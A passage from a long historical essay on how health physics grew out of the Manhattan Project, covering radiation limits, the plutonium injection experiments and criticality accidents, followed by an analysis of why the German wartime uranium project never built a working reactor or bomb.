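The test confirmed the main prediction, that the device would explode with great force, and Lewis writes that it verified the calculations for the design. But the details were less certain, and the explosion was stronger than many of the scientists had expected. Rhodes puts it at the equivalent of 18,000 tons of TNT, and the official figure after the war was 21,000. Chadwick summarizes a 2021 analysis of the debris that raised the estimate to 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. The scientists could tell from a single successful test that the remaining errors were not fatal, but not where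 those errors were.

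## Health physics, a safety discipline formed inside the Manhattan Project

The people who purified plutonium and shaped it for the Trinity test also had to avoid poisoning themselves with it. In the summer of 1942 the Met Lab set up a division to protect them, and its work grew into health physics, the profession that protects people from radiation. Of all the wartime efforts, it comes closest to AI safety research, since its members tried to prevent harm from a technology their colleagues were still building. They developed instruments and working rules quickly, but finding out how much radiation a person could safely absorb took much longer.

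### Injuries, dial painters and the first limits

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by July 1896 a doctor had published a case of severe skin damage. By 1903 experiments on animals had shown that X-rays could cause cancer. Many radiologists still tested their tubes by holding a hand in the beam, and they had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, as the European Environment Agency points out. They then adopted the roentgen, which measures how strongly X-rays ionize air, or knock electrons loose from its atoms.

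The early radiation limits were based on observations of people who seemed unharmed. In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated that technicians in well-shielded rooms received about a tenth of the dose that reddens skin each month. None showed any injury, so he divided by ten for safety and recommended a monthly limit of one-hundredth of the skin-reddening dose. In 1934 an American advisory committee chose a similar limit, 0.1 roentgen a day. Experts called such a limit a tolerance dose, an amount that a worker could supposedly receive indefinitely without harm. A history of standards in Los Alamos Science's *Radiation Protection and the Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) stresses that these limits were judgment calls.

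The absence of harm in a small group is weak evidence that a dose is safe. If twenty workers receive a dose and none falls ill, the true risk could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that risk all twenty would stay healthy about one time in twenty. A short study can also miss cancers, which may appear decades after exposure.

Harm from radium could take decades to appear. From about 1917, American workers painted watch dials with luminous radium paint and used their lips to bring their brushes to a point. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where it emits alpha particles. These cannot penetrate skin, but inside the body they badly damage nearby cells. Many painters developed a disease that destroyed the jaw, and some developed bone cancer, typically 10 to 30 years after exposure.

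The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated the government's Cold War experiments and reported in 1995, describes what followed. Just before the war, experts met, mainly at the Navy's request, to set a standard for dial factories. Their chairman, Robley Evans, had learned to measure radium in living people. Among 27 exposed people, harm seemed to occur only in those who had retained at least 1 microgram of radium. In 1941 the experts again divided by ten and set the limit at 0.1 microgram, an amount at which, Evans recalled, they would "feel comfortable if our own wife or daughter were the subject". This was about 24 years after the first exposures and a year before the Manhattan Project needed the limit.

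### The Health Division

The Met Lab set up its Health Division in July 1942, five months before the Chicago reactor first ran. Its head, Robert Stone, was a radiologist who had treated cancer patients with radiation from a Berkeley cyclotron. Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, led the radiation measurement group, which included Karl Morgan. Herbert Parker, a medical physicist, came from Seattle. They already knew how to detect faint radiation or how to give patients measured doses, so this too was a mobilization of existing skills. Three of the four doctors who ran the project's main health groups had worked at the same Berkeley laboratory in 1941.

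The name "health physics" suited physicists working on health, and it also helped keep their work secret. Nuclear Museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017) gives both reasons for the name, while the National Park Service's *Health Physics* mentions only secrecy.

The group spread as the project grew. In 1943 Parker organized the program at Oak Ridge, where he was one of the first three people with the title of health physicist. In 1944 he moved to Hanford to set up another program. Morgan directed health physics at Oak Ridge from 1944 to 1972. Stafford Warren, a radiologist from the University of Rochester, became medical director of the whole Manhattan Project in November 1943, with the rank of colonel.

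Louis Hempelmann, a young doctor, took charge of health at Los Alamos in March 1943. One of the laboratory's planners told him to expect fifty or sixty men to be exposed to radiation, with hazards no worse than those around a cyclotron. Two months later the project moved the final purification of plutonium to Los Alamos, and the chemistry and metallurgy staff grew from about 20 to about 400. Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* that much of the new work used dry materials, so people could breathe in plutonium dust.

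### Badges, units and rules

Wollan's group needed instruments that a worker could wear all day. A film badge holds photographic film, which darkens when exposed to radiation, and technicians compare it with film that received known doses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* credits Wollan and his colleagues with inventing the badge. But the Nuclear Museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before the Manhattan Project* (2017) dates its adoption to the 1920s, and describes an even earlier manufacturer of X-ray tubes who carried a photographic plate and developed it every night. The wartime group probably turned a known idea into a reliable routine.

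A pocket dosimeter shows a radiation dose immediately, while film must be developed first. The dosimeter contains an electrically charged fiber that moves along a scale as radiation drains the charge. Other detectors were much less convenient, and some weighed 20 pounds.

Stone also looked for a change in the body that would show how much radiation a person had absorbed. A low white blood cell count often suggested an overdose, but normal counts varied too much from person to person for a count to indicate the dose. Nobody found a better indicator, so the doctors continued the blood tests.

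Parker worked on the units. The roentgen describes X-rays in air, but reactor workers also faced neutrons and alpha particles, and some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy. Parker defined a unit of energy absorbed in tissue, the rep, and then a unit of biological effect, the rem:

dose in rem = dose in rep × relative biological effectiveness.

The factor for X-rays is 1. In the 1940s the accepted safe dose was 0.1 roentgen a day for X-rays but 0.01 rep a day for tissue exposed to alpha particles, which implies a factor of 10 for alpha particles. A piece of tissue that absorbed 0.05 rep of X-rays and 0.005 rep of alpha particles in a day would have received 0.05 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.1 rem, the daily limit. Parker could define the rem without doing experiments, but the factors had to come from experiments on living things.

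The Manhattan Project developed rules for handling plutonium almost as quickly as it produced the plutonium. Early in 1944 the Met Lab laid linoleum on its floors, issued masks, gloves and outer clothing, and banned eating in laboratories. Los Alamos adopted similar rules at the beginning of March. By the end of April, the Met Lab had proposed a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ micrograms of plutonium per cubic centimeter of air. A worker who breathed 10 cubic meters of such air every working day, 300 days a year, would inhale about 3 micrograms in two years.

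To find out who had inhaled dust, the staff wiped workers' nostrils with moist filter paper and put the paper in an alpha detector. A hundred counts a minute was evidence of exposure. In May 1944 Ted Magel, who was making some of the first plutonium metal, registered 11,372. He had apparently lifted the lid of a crucible without his respirator to make sure the experiment was set up correctly.

### How the plutonium limit fell

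On 5 January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, whose chemists would soon be handling much larger amounts of plutonium, urged Stone to find out where it went in the body. Two weeks later the project's managers adopted a provisional limit without waiting for the answer. They started from radium. Weight for weight, radium undergoes about 17 times as many decays as plutonium, and its decay products emit further alpha particles, which roughly triple the energy released. Plutonium therefore seemed about 50 times less dangerous, which gave a limit of

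0.1 microgram × 50 = 5 micrograms.

Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, thought the factor of 50 was probably the worst case. Joseph Hamilton, who was about to start animal experiments at Berkeley, guessed even 10 micrograms would be "very conservative".

In early February Hamilton received 11 milligrams, about two percent of all the plutonium the Oak Ridge reactor had produced, and he reported first results from rats the same month. Hardly any plutonium passed from the gut into the blood, but the body kept most of what did get in. In 25 days, rats excreted about 55 percent of a radium dose but only about 28 percent of a plutonium dose. Much of the plutonium went to the liver. The plutonium in bone stayed on the surfaces near the marrow, which makes blood cells, whereas radium spread through the hard mineral. Experiments at the Met Lab then compared the two directly. They were about equally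 toxic at doses that killed animals within a month, but at lower doses plutonium was typically about 4 times less toxic than radium, rather than 50 times.

A conference in Chicago in May 1945 failed to agree on a new limit. Within a week Wright Langham, a biochemist at Los Alamos, proposed a "conservative arbitrary limit" of 1 microgram, because the laboratory needed some figure to work with. The project adopted it at the end of June.

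| Date | Limit for plutonium in the body | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1944 | 5 micrograms | Alpha energy compared with radium |
| June 1945 | 1 microgram | Animal experiments |
| 1945, Hanford only | 0.5 microgram | Remote handling made a stricter limit practicable |
| September 1949 | 0.1 microgram | Conference at Chalk River, Canada; animal data on acute toxicity |
| January 1950 | 0.5 microgram | New calculation after Los Alamos objected |

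The 1949 figure comes from ACHRE, while the history in Los Alamos Science gives the equivalent of about 0.5 microgram. By ACHRE's account, Langham protested to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project in 1947. He gave scientific reasons and also warned that the new limit might add millions of dollars to the cost of laboratories. Four days later, five men met in Washington, kept no minutes, and agreed on 0.5 microgram. Lauriston Taylor (1980), who had organized the American standards committee, wrote that practical needs usually dictate such standards, which "must always represent some degree of compromise".

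The limit in force in 1995 was still equivalent to about half a microgram, although experts had changed the reasoning behind it. By that standard, the first guess was ten times too high and the limit of June 1945 was within a factor of two. The wartime staff got that close in a year and a half without having seen a human cancer caused by plutonium, using data from rats and the radium cases and a deliberate margin of caution.

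### Measuring plutonium inside a worker

A limit on plutonium in the body was of little use without a way to measure how much was there. Alpha particles do not escape through the skin, so a detector held against a worker would find nothing. On 1 August 1944, a sealed tube at Los Alamos spurted about 10 milligrams of plutonium in solution, and some of it went into the mouth of a chemist, Don Mastick. Hempelmann pumped Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much plutonium remained in his body.

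The laboratory decided to work backward from urine. If a person excretes a fraction f of the plutonium in the body each day, and a day's urine contains an amount U, then the body holds about

B = U / f.

In animals, f, the fraction excreted each day, settled at about 0.01 percent. At that rate, a worker with 1 microgram in the body would excrete 0.1 nanogram a day. That amount emits about 14 alpha particles a minute, and a typical detector would register half of them, so the chemists were looking for about 7 counts a minute.

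Oppenheimer approved the research two weeks after the accident but wanted fewer than ten people on it. By February 1945, when Hanford's plutonium began to arrive, the researchers had a sensitive enough method. They also found that dust was contaminating the samples. Samples that workers collected at home averaged 20 counts a minute, compared with 2.2 when workers stayed away from the laboratory for two days, bathed, and gave samples in a special hospital room.

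It took a few chemists about six months to learn to measure U. The fraction f was harder to find because excretion rates differed as much as fivefold between animal species. If the human rate was twice the assumed rate, every estimate of a worker's plutonium was double the true amount.

### The plutonium injections

In March 1945 the urine tests suggested that some workers had close to 1 microgram of plutonium in their bodies, or more. Hempelmann, with Oppenheimer's endorsement, asked Warren's medical office to arrange for a hospital patient to receive a known amount of plutonium, so that Los Alamos could measure how much the patient excreted. They had agreed in principle to such experiments the previous August. Moss and Eckhardt say in the laboratory's own journal that there was no time for another series of animal experiments before the bomb test in July. On 10 April a doctor at Oak Ridge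 injected 4.7 micrograms into a cement worker who was recovering from a car accident. By July 1947, doctors at Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco had injected eighteen patients.

The injections could not benefit the patients. In 1974 AEC investigators examined sixteen of the medical charts and found no record of consent in fifteen. The exception was a patient injected after the agency began to require documented consent in April 1947. ACHRE found evidence that the patients in Rochester and California never learned that they were part of an experiment that would not help them.

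The doctors mostly chose people they expected to die before a cancer could develop, but they were sometimes wrong. A house painter in San Francisco, diagnosed with stomach cancer, turned out to have an ulcer. He lived for almost 21 years and received the largest total dose of the eighteen patients. Another patient was a four-year-old boy with bone cancer. Two patients in Chicago received 95 micrograms each, 95 times the limit for workers at the time.

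Siegfried Hecker (1995), then the director of Los Alamos, accepted that nobody could do the plutonium experiments in that way today, but he pointed to the enormous and immediate pressure for data. That pressure may explain the haste of April 1945, but it can't explain most of the injections, because doctors gave fifteen of the eighteen after Japan had surrendered. The schedule didn't rule out asking patients first, either. From November 1944, doctors at Rochester gave polonium, another radioactive element, to five cancer patients. According to Moss and Eckhardt, all five volunteered after hearing that it was radioactive.

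The injections did produce useful data. The first patient's excretion settled at about 0.02 percent a day, twice the rate in animals, though in later patients the rate slowly fell to 0.01 percent or below. Langham used these results and data from workers to derive a formula that doctors have used ever since, with some changes, to monitor people who handle plutonium.

He and the Rochester doctors wrote up the experiments in 1950 as *Distribution and Excretion of Plutonium Administered Intravenously to Man*, which the AEC kept from the public until 1971. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* attributes the secrecy to public relations and fear of legal liability more than to national security, and quotes an official who worried in 1947 about "a devastating lawsuit". The House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) criticized these and other experiments,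 but the plutonium experiments became widely known only in 1993, when the Albuquerque Tribune identified five of the patients.

### Safety and the schedule

Safety research also competed with bomb work for people and attention. Oppenheimer had limited the work on urine tests, and he wanted biological experiments done elsewhere if possible. In March 1945 he complained to Warren that Los Alamos probably faced much worse hazards than any other site, and that the central medical program should take the laboratory's problems more seriously.

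That June, Hempelmann warned the head of the chemistry division that exposures in the group recovering used plutonium seemed to be "getting completely out of hand". He intended to have anyone who reached the limit removed from the work. But the test was about three weeks away, and many people were working seven days a week. Some of the most heavily exposed were soldiers in their early twenties, who had many more years in which to develop cancer than most of the injected patients.

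Planning for fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after an explosion, also started late. James Nolan, a doctor who worked with Hempelmann, traveled to Oak Ridge to warn Groves about it only a month or so before Trinity. Groves then accepted a plan to monitor the surrounding country and evacuate people if necessary. On the day of the test, a few monitors followed the cloud by car, and they did not find one family's ranch, in an area of heavy fallout, until the next day. Five days after the test, Warren told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band about 90 miles long, and that the site was too small for another test of that size. The staff knew how to measure fallout, but they had too few monitors and too little time to map where people lived, problems that more money and an earlier start would have fixed.

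The two most famous radiation deaths came after the war. Physicists at Los Alamos assembled pieces of plutonium and other materials by hand to find out how close the assemblies were to a chain reaction. They called this "tickling the dragon's tail", which gave Barton Hacker's history of radiation safety on the project, *The dragon's tail* (1987), its title. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a brick onto one of these assemblies and set off a brief chain reaction. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment when his screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

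Neither death was due to a gap in scientific knowledge. The physicists understood the danger, and Los Alamos could have required remote control from the start, as it did after Slotin's accident. The wartime deadline cannot explain why people were still doing such work by hand nine months after Daghlian's accident, and overconfidence is a more likely reason. Fatal radiation accidents were still rare. The Nuclear Museum cites Wellerstein's count of 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos between 1943 and 1946, most of them in construction. That count would not include any cancers that developed later.

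### A new profession and the wait for evidence

Universities began to train health physicists in the late 1940s. The Health Physics Society was formed in 1956, fourteen years after the Health Division, and the first volume of its journal, *Health Physics*, appeared in 1958.

Over the same period, experts repeatedly lowered the permitted dose from sources outside the body. The tolerance dose of 1934 amounts to about 30 rem a year. The Chalk River conference recommended about 15 rem a year for bone marrow in 1949, and by 1958 the American and international committees had set a limit of about 5 rem a year for workers. At first the experts worried most about inherited mutations, partly because of an early analysis of the atomic-bomb survivors that later work did not confirm. By about 1961 the survivors had raised rates of leukemia. Solid tumors followed, typically 25 to 40 years after exposure.

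The survivors' cancers give some idea of the risk that the wartime limit allowed. By 1990 the international commission was working with about 4 extra cancer deaths per 10,000 people for each rem. A worker who received the full tolerance dose for a year would have had an added risk of

30 × 0.0004 = 0.012,

or 1.2 percent, and about 6 percent after five such years. This is a rough figure, since it extrapolates from people who received high doses all at once, and the limit was a ceiling, not a typical dose. But in August 1945 the Los Alamos safety handbook still defined a tolerance dose as one that would be "absolutely safe".

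More money would not have produced this evidence by 1945. A larger study gives a more precise answer, but if a cancer takes twenty years to appear, extra staff cannot shorten the wait. The Health Division could base a plutonium limit on human cases in 1944 only because dial painters had begun swallowing radium in 1917.

Experiments on short-lived animals partly avoided the wait. By the end of 1945 a few rats and mice had developed bone tumors, although hardly any of the experiments had lasted more than seven months. After the war, according to ORNL, thousands of experiments on mice at Oak Ridge led to lower limits for people. But rats can tolerate an amount of radium that, relative to body weight, would kill a person, so quick results from rats left the human risk uncertain. Experiments on dogs took longer. In one that began in 1952, four of the twelve dogs in one group developed bone cancer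 and lived for an average of 9.9 years after the injection.

To learn how plutonium affected people, there was no substitute for following exposed workers. Hempelmann tracked a group of heavily exposed men from Los Alamos for the rest of his career. After 27 years, he and his colleagues concluded that plutonium seemed in practice less hazardous to handle than radium, but they had only about 25 men to study, too few to rule out a modest increase in cancer.

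## Why the German uranium project did not produce a reactor or a bomb

Health physicists had to wait for cancers that take decades to appear. The German uranium project had no such natural limit, and it began with the same published physics as the American one. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and in 1939 the German Army set up the world's first military office for nuclear energy. Yet by the end of the war German physicists had not achieved even a weak self-sustaining chain reaction. Something other than starting knowledge must explain the difference, and people have argued since 1945 about what it was.

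### From the first letters to Haigerloch

In April 1939, six months before Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt, the Göttingen physicist Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry about nuclear energy, and the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office about very powerful explosives. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a comparison of early reactor experiments in six countries, describes how these letters led to two rival programs. When war began in September, the Army Ordnance Office took over the civilian program and its uranium. It put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge and asked Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, to work out how a chain reaction might be used.

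Heisenberg concluded in reports in December 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor could run on natural uranium if very pure carbon or heavy water slowed the neutrons. Heavy water contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water. He also concluded that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235. He reached these conclusions before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in Britain.

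The first experiments were small. In 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) to slow the neutrons and asked for all the available uranium, but he received about 185 kilograms, far too little. Groups in Leipzig and Berlin tried layers of uranium with water, paraffin or heavy water. In the spring of 1942, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig finally detected more neutrons leaving their apparatus than its neutron source supplied. They had used more than half a ton of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Fermi's group in Chicago reached a similar stage that June or July, so the two reactor programs were roughly level then. On 23 June a hydrogen explosion destroyed the Leipzig apparatus.

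By then the Army had withdrawn. In December 1941, with the German advance stalled outside Moscow, the Army's head of research told the institutes that he could justify the work only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. After a formal review in February 1942, the Army returned the project to the civilian Reich Research Council and did not attempt industrial production. In June, eight months after Roosevelt approved the American program, the new armaments minister Albert Speer met Heisenberg, other scientists and several generals. Heisenberg advised that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a larger reactor.

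The bunker was ready by the spring of 1944, but the Berlin group had to leave the city at the end of January 1945. They rebuilt their last experiment in a rock cellar in the southern village of Haigerloch, where they hung 664 uranium cubes on wires in about 1.5 tons of heavy water. The chain reaction did not become self-sustaining, and they estimated that the assembly would have to be 50 percent larger. American troops captured the village on 23 April.

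In 2009 Italian nuclear engineers modeled the Haigerloch reactor with modern software and found that k, the growth factor of the chain reaction, was about 0.85. Even a chain reaction that dies out multiplies the neutrons from a source. Each source neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, or about 6.7 when k is 0.85. The physicists could therefore see a strong effect while still being well short of a working reactor. The model suggests that the cubes were too close together. Neutrons need to travel about 11 centimeters through heavy water to slow down, but the gaps between neighboring cubes were only 5 to 8 centimeters.

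The surviving uranium confirms that no German reactor ran for long, if at all. In a 2015 study described by Reed, Klaus Mayer and colleagues analyzed one cube and a plate from an earlier Berlin design. Both contained only the trace of plutonium that occurs naturally and showed no sign of exposure to a reactor's neutrons.

### The two projects in numbers

The German project had fewer than 100 staff, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). Nearly all were existing employees of universities and research institutes. At Leipzig, Döpel worked with his wife Klara, a lawyer, and one technician. Hardly any industrial companies took part except those that processed uranium.

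| | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Fewer than 100 | 125,310 at the peak |
| Cost | About 10 million marks | $1.89 billion |
| Uranium in the key reactor experiment | About 1.5 tons (Haigerloch, 1945) | About 42 tonnes, mostly oxide (Chicago, 1942) |
| Heavy water | About 1.5 tons at Haigerloch | About 30 tonnes made by late 1945, partly in Canada |
| Cyclotrons working in 1939 | None, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn | 9 |

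Popp and de Klerk convert the German budget to $2 million, about a thousandth of the American one. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, it would be $4 million, still only about a five-hundredth.

Germany could evidently afford a crash program, because it paid for one to build the V-2 rocket. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, 200 times as much as the uranium project. Popp and colleagues judge that this burdened the German economy about as heavily as $2 billion burdened the American one. The Nazi state also used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced laborers on the rocket program, and a third of them died.

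Nor was there a shortage of uranium ore. After occupying Belgium, Germany took about 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from a mining company there. Popp and de Klerk report that none of it went to the research program, which used uranium from Czech mines instead. The cube and plate that Mayer's group analyzed both came from Czech ore, which fits their account. (Reed mentions one exception, an unsuccessful experiment in 1940 with a uranium compound seized from the Belgian company.)

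### Graphite and heavy water

After the war, Heisenberg blamed the choice of heavy water on a mistaken measurement by Walther Bothe of Heidelberg. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen sent neutrons through a tightly packed sphere of graphite, a form of carbon, to find out how much it absorbed. They measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons typically spread before being absorbed. The absorption cross section is then

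σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²),

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering. Bothe's value for L, 36 centimeters, gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, or thousandths of a barn. He attributed 1.7 of these to impurities and 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction could grow if the figure exceeded 7.8, so Bothe concluded that graphite was hardly worth considering.

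Reed's 2020 account still calls this an experimental error. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) checked the German reports, simulated the experiment, and reached a different conclusion in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Heisenberg had suggested that air between the blocks absorbed neutrons, but even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the result. Bothe did use too low a value for σₛ, but so did Fermi. The corrected absorption cross section of Bothe's graphite is about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite. Pure carbon accounts for only about 3.2, and most of the rest came from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe was therefore right that German graphite was a poor choice, but he wrongly attributed the problem to the carbon instead of the boron.

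The Americans had almost the same difficulty. Two weeks before Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned some graphite and tested the ash for boron. He found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped during the burning. A physicist at National Carbon, the largest American graphite manufacturer, dismissed the idea. He had measured the boron in samples of the same graphite, which another company had made. Szilard kept raising it, but National Carbon did not want to start a long research program to make boron-free graphite. In the winter of 1941–42, two of the project's physicists visited a small Pennsylvania company that had found an unusually pure raw material, a petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. An experiment with the company's graphite in May 1942 came very close to a chain reaction. The project then used the highest wartime priority to take over National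 Carbon's capacity.

Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found boron in Bothe's type of graphite within a few months. The Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly. The Army mentioned the boron in its February 1942 review but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. If Hanle's result had reached Bothe, it would have corrected the physics, but Germany would still have lacked a better raw material.

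Whether Germany could have obtained purer graphite is disputed. In 1947 the manufacturer, Siemens, wrote to Heisenberg that it could have supplied some. Popp and de Klerk cited this letter in 2023 to argue that the science had not required Germany to give up graphite. They also cited a 1980 calculation that a larger reactor would have worked even with Bothe's figure, but Park and colleagues think it would have been impractically large. By 2026 Popp and de Klerk, now writing with Reed, had accepted the new analysis and called heavy water the correct choice. They also date the Army's choice to May 1940, eight months before the measurement by Bothe that supposedly justified it. If they are right, his result only confirmed the decision.

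The project depended on a single plant in occupied Norway for its heavy water, which the plant produced as a by-product of making fertilizer. The plant made about 10 kilograms a month at first, and Harteck's improvements eventually raised this to 180. After their success in 1942, Heisenberg and Döpel estimated that a working reactor would need about five tons. Producing that much would have taken about 42 years at the original rate or 28 months at the improved one, and Allied commandos and bombers repeatedly interrupted the supply. The American project's backup heavy-water plants produced about twenty times as much as the Haigerloch experiment contained.

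### What Heisenberg understood about a bomb

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Hahn did not believe it at first, and Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" had bluffed the authorities. That evening Heisenberg estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Just over a week later, he gave a far smaller and much more accurate estimate in a lecture to his colleagues.

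Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought the recordings settled the question. *The German Uranium Project* (Bethe, 2000) argues that Heisenberg could not have worked on a bomb during the war, because in 1945 he did not know how to calculate its critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, had earlier attributed the mistake to temporary confusion. Heisenberg quickly corrected the mistake. This could support either view, but it shows that he could do the calculation once he knew that somebody had built a bomb.

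The recordings are less reliable as evidence about the other scientists. Not everyone joined in the conversation, and knowledge had circulated poorly within the project, as *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out. Hahn's ignorance is therefore weak evidence of what Heisenberg or Diebner knew.

The wartime documents are better evidence. Heisenberg's reactor report devoted about half of one of its 42 pages to an explosive, which he described as something like a runaway reactor. The Army's 1942 review drew on about 140 secret reports, yet its technical part did not discuss how fast neutrons split uranium-235, the process a bomb depends on. The review estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, a sensible range, but cited no research to support it.

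Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb program was the lack of anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, because officials had no proper assessment on which to base a large commitment. This is plausible, but the memorandum also underestimated the uranium needed, which made a bomb look easier than it was. A more accurate German calculation might have encouraged officials less. Germany would still have had to separate the uranium isotopes, and the American separation plants at Oak Ridge used about 1 percent of the electricity generated in the United States. By Popp and colleagues' production figures, the same amount would have been about 3 percent of Germany's supply.

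### Whether the scientists held back

Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, calls Heisenberg's part in the project the most controversial aspect of his life. In the 1950s the journalist Robert Jungk suggested in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* that German physicists had avoided building a bomb for reasons of conscience. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately steered the authorities away from one. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) claims more modestly that Heisenberg honestly believed a bomb was beyond Germany's wartime means and was glad that this spared him a moral decision.

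Jungk wrote before the project's secret reports became available, and the scientists had obvious reasons to prefer his version. Reed describes how the scientists at Farm Hall moved from disbelief to the comforting idea that they had failed on purpose. Some of them had also raised the possibility of explosives themselves. Harteck had written to the War Office about explosives before the war. In 1940 Heisenberg's close collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, and the Army took up the idea enthusiastically in its review two years later.

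Popp and de Klerk revived the argument in a different form in 2023. They claimed that the scientists, and even the Army office, avoided progress on a reactor as well as a bomb so that politicians would not become interested. Their best evidence concerns cyclotrons, which physicists needed to make and study the first traces of plutonium. Speer offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as America's, but Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked experience. Yet the German physicist Wolfgang Gentner had trained on a cyclotron at Berkeley. Heisenberg also helped keep the Copenhagen cyclotron from being moved to Berlin, and Gentner agreed with his French colleagues not to let the one in Paris be used for military purposes.

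These actions show that some people restrained themselves on some occasions, but not that they followed a common policy. Heisenberg also wanted to protect Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Low priority would explain equally well why Bothe's own cyclotron in Heidelberg took six years to build. Scientists also had selfish reasons not to draw attention to themselves, since the project exempted them from military service and left them free to pursue their own research. Popp and de Klerk themselves found no sign of collusion. In their 2026 paper with Reed, they still say that the scientists did not try to build a bomb, but they conclude that "we will never know" whether distrust of the regime held the scientists back.

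### Rival groups and missing colleagues

In his earlier paper, *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs*, Manfred Popp attributes the failure partly to weak leadership and a half-hearted effort. The reactor experiments are an example. Heisenberg preferred flat plates of uranium, partly because they made the calculations easier. At the Army's site in Gottow, near Berlin, Diebner's group tried cubes suspended in heavy water, and by late 1943 it had the best results of any German experiment. The Berlin group nevertheless built its next two reactors with plates and did not use cubes until Haigerloch.

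The two groups also divided scarce materials. Reed (2019), in *A note on German uranium stores*, puts the German supply at 1,064 cubes, weighing about 2.5 tons in total. The Haigerloch reactor contained 400 fewer, and a reactor half as large again would have needed about 1,000. Karl Wirtz, who worked on the Berlin reactors, later thought that pooling all the uranium and heavy water would have produced a chain reaction. But the cubes at Haigerloch were already too close together, so adding more would have helped only with more heavy water and a larger vessel. Even then, Germany would have had only a small experimental reactor in 1945, more than two years after the Chicago reactor.

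Secrecy made cooperation harder. From early 1940 the Army restricted the exchange of results even within the project, and it never brought groups working on the same subject together to compare progress. Some members supported the Nazi party while others distrusted it, which discouraged open criticism. The armed forces did little to protect the project's staff and in 1941 drafted ten younger employees at its main institute, including nearly all the doctoral students who worked on uranium.

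The Nazi regime had also driven out many of Germany's best physicists, including Bethe, Frisch, Peierls and Meitner. Popp and de Klerk warn against concluding that too few good people remained. The refugees knew their former colleagues well and feared that they would succeed. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had left Berlin for the United States, warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. The emigration probably mattered most because of what the refugees did elsewhere. Frisch and Peierls, who had trained under many of the same teachers as the physicists who stayed, gave the British government the assessment that the German government never received.

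### A bomb too distant to affect the war

Walker's simpler explanation is that officials saw little need for a new weapon while Germany was winning quickly, and that once the war turned against them, they needed weapons that would be ready soon. According to Popp and de Klerk, the Army wanted results within about nine months. No reactor program could have promised a weapon in that time, so the decision can be explained without sabotage or a serious scientific mistake.

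The officials' judgment was sound. The United States needed three years and nine months from Roosevelt's approval to its first test, even with far more money and no air raids on its factories. At the same pace, a German program that started with the Army's review in February 1942 would have tested a bomb in November 1945, six months after Germany surrendered.

Walker and Popp disagree more about how hard the scientists worked than about this decision. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker concludes that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The state did not attempt the necessary industrial program, but he thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists because nobody studied plutonium or worked out how a bomb would function. The gaps in the 1942 review support them on bomb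 physics, and it is hard to see why a group working as hard as it could would have given Harteck so little uranium. But the scientists had a good excuse for not studying plutonium, since they lacked cyclotrons, and Walker's account of the official decision does not depend on how hard they worked. Reed's review of the book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the failure.

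### Why the same physics was not enough

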